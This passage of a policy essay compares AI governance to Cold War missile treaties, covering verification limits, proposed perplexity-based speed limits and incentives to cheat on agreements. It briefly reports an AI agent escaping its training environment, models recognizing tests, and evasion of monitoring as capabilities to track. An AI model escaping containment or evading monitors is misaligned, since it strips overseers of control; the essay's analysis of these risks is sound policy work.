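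Keeping the method secret is also risky, because if several states are going to build powerful AI anyway, all but one of them will have worse safeguards. A government would have to weigh the greater risk of an accident if it kept the method secret against the greater number of people who could misuse an AI that obeyed them if it shared it.

### A ban on alignment

A literal copy of the ABM Treaty would limit alignment research, because the treaty limited missile defenses and deliberately left each side vulnerable. This has some logic in the race game, where two states that trust each other hold back at 60 percent confidence in alignment but race at 90 percent, so a ban on better methods would keep them holding back.

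But if a race broke out despite the ban, each state would expect to lose 40, compared with 10 if both raced with the better method. The ban is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a race is below 25 percent. In 2026 fear of losing control has delayed some companies by weeks, and no government has stopped building.

The ban would be perverse for other reasons too. Unlike a missile in its silo, poorly aligned AI can do harm that nobody intends, including to countries that never signed the treaty. Inspectors would also struggle to decide what the ban covered. The training that makes a chatbot safe also teaches it to follow instructions, so strict enforcement would forbid companies to make their products work.

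### What a treaty could limit instead

The limits on offensive weapons that Kosygin wanted are a better model for AI. A treaty could slow the growth of the danger while leaving everyone free to work on protection against it. Of the things governments could limit, the easiest to check are not the most important.

| What the treaty limits | What outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
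| Release of new models | Which models people can use | An AI could escape before its developer released it |
| Computing power | Data centers, chips and electricity use | Better methods get more out of the same chips |
| Capability | Test results, if inspectors can reach the model | Developers could hide results, and models may recognize tests |
| AI-run AI research | Very little without access to a developer's systems | It is hard to say when AI has stopped helping researchers and begun replacing them |

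The dispute at Reykjavik was over whether missile defense research should stay in the laboratory. A shield that stayed there could not protect its owner from retaliation, so the restriction would have preserved deterrence. A powerful AI is dangerous even in the laboratory, because it might escape during training and an intelligence recursion could happen without any product reaching the public. A treaty that restricted only release would therefore miss the most important stage, which is development.

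The ABM Treaty worked partly because the radars it limited were large and slow to build. When the Soviet Union began one near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, American officials could see that the treaty prohibited a radar there. The White House called it a direct violation in 1985, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. Data centers are the nearest AI equivalent to those radars, but counting them under a treaty would not reveal what their owners were doing inside.

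The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider verification the central difficulty. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues summarize Vaynman and Volpe's chapter as placing AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply mixed and often work identically. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets, which no government would readily allow.

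Nuclear inspectors solved a smaller version of this problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without dismantling the missiles. No such measurement exists for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

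Speed is another obstacle. The ABM talks took two and a half years, and the missiles changed little in that time. An AI agreement that took as long could be out of date before anyone signed it. A further obstacle is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the missiles and could decide to stop.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize instead of limiting AI itself. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel," would set standards for military systems, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant systems and companies that ignored the standards could lose access to valuable markets.

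The cartel would be more useful for controlling AI weapons than for preventing a race to superintelligence. A bid for AI dominance could begin with a general-purpose model that a company built for ordinary customers. The model would count as civilian until its owner found another use for it, and by then the state might already be far ahead.

### A common speed limit

The most detailed recent proposals for limiting capability come from companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord did not limit how capable the companies' models could become.

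Two months later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

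Altman and Brockman argued for limits even if developers succeed in building perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a brief comment with the same title as the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

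Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Pretraining loss expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for using perplexity to compare developers and published OpenAI's figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Information needed to verify a limit is often useful to rivals too.

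In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures and three objections. He points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

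Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside by training a model so that its loss looks worse without making it less capable. And a limit on the first stage of training would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A poorly chosen limit could therefore make AI less safe while slowing it down, much as limiting missiles but not warheads encouraged both superpowers to put more warheads on each missile.

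It is uncertain how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) says that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a year's progress would take about two years under such a limit.

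Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the danger both companies want to avoid, AI that improves itself without human oversight. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that the share of development work done by AI deserves as much attention as the usual measures of performance. But only the developer can easily measure that share, so a limit on it would be the hardest of these for a foreign government to verify.

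### When confidence loosens the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic have both already delayed training. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its training environment, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

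These delays are the best evidence so far that fear of losing control can slow a developer. But they are short and end when the developer is satisfied with its safeguards. Anthropic would presumably have waited less if it had been more confident in its alignment methods, which is the pattern the missile defense analogy predicts.

The proposed limits would work similarly. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. A laboratory that believed it had made an alignment breakthrough could therefore cross first, and its competitors would have to watch it pull ahead or find reasons to think they had reached the milestone too.

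Sharing could solve this problem. If a laboratory had to give its competitors the method it used to pass a limit, everyone could pass it at about the same time, much as Reagan hoped the superpowers would adopt missile shields together. A common body of experts could also judge the method, so that the most optimistic laboratory would not decide for everyone. But laboratories would have less reason to invest in a method they had to give away, and governments might forbid sharing it with foreign competitors.

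A shared alignment breakthrough would also make the next limit harder to enforce. In the race game, a state with a 60 percent chance of keeping control expects to lose by breaking an agreement and racing alone, so the agreement needs little policing. At 90 percent, the state expects to gain 12.5. If getting caught would stop the attempt and leave the state with a loss of 20, the chance of detection would have to be above 38 percent to deter it. Better alignment makes cheating more tempting because it is less likely to end in catastrophe, so a limit that companies can keep on trust today may need inspectors and penalties later.
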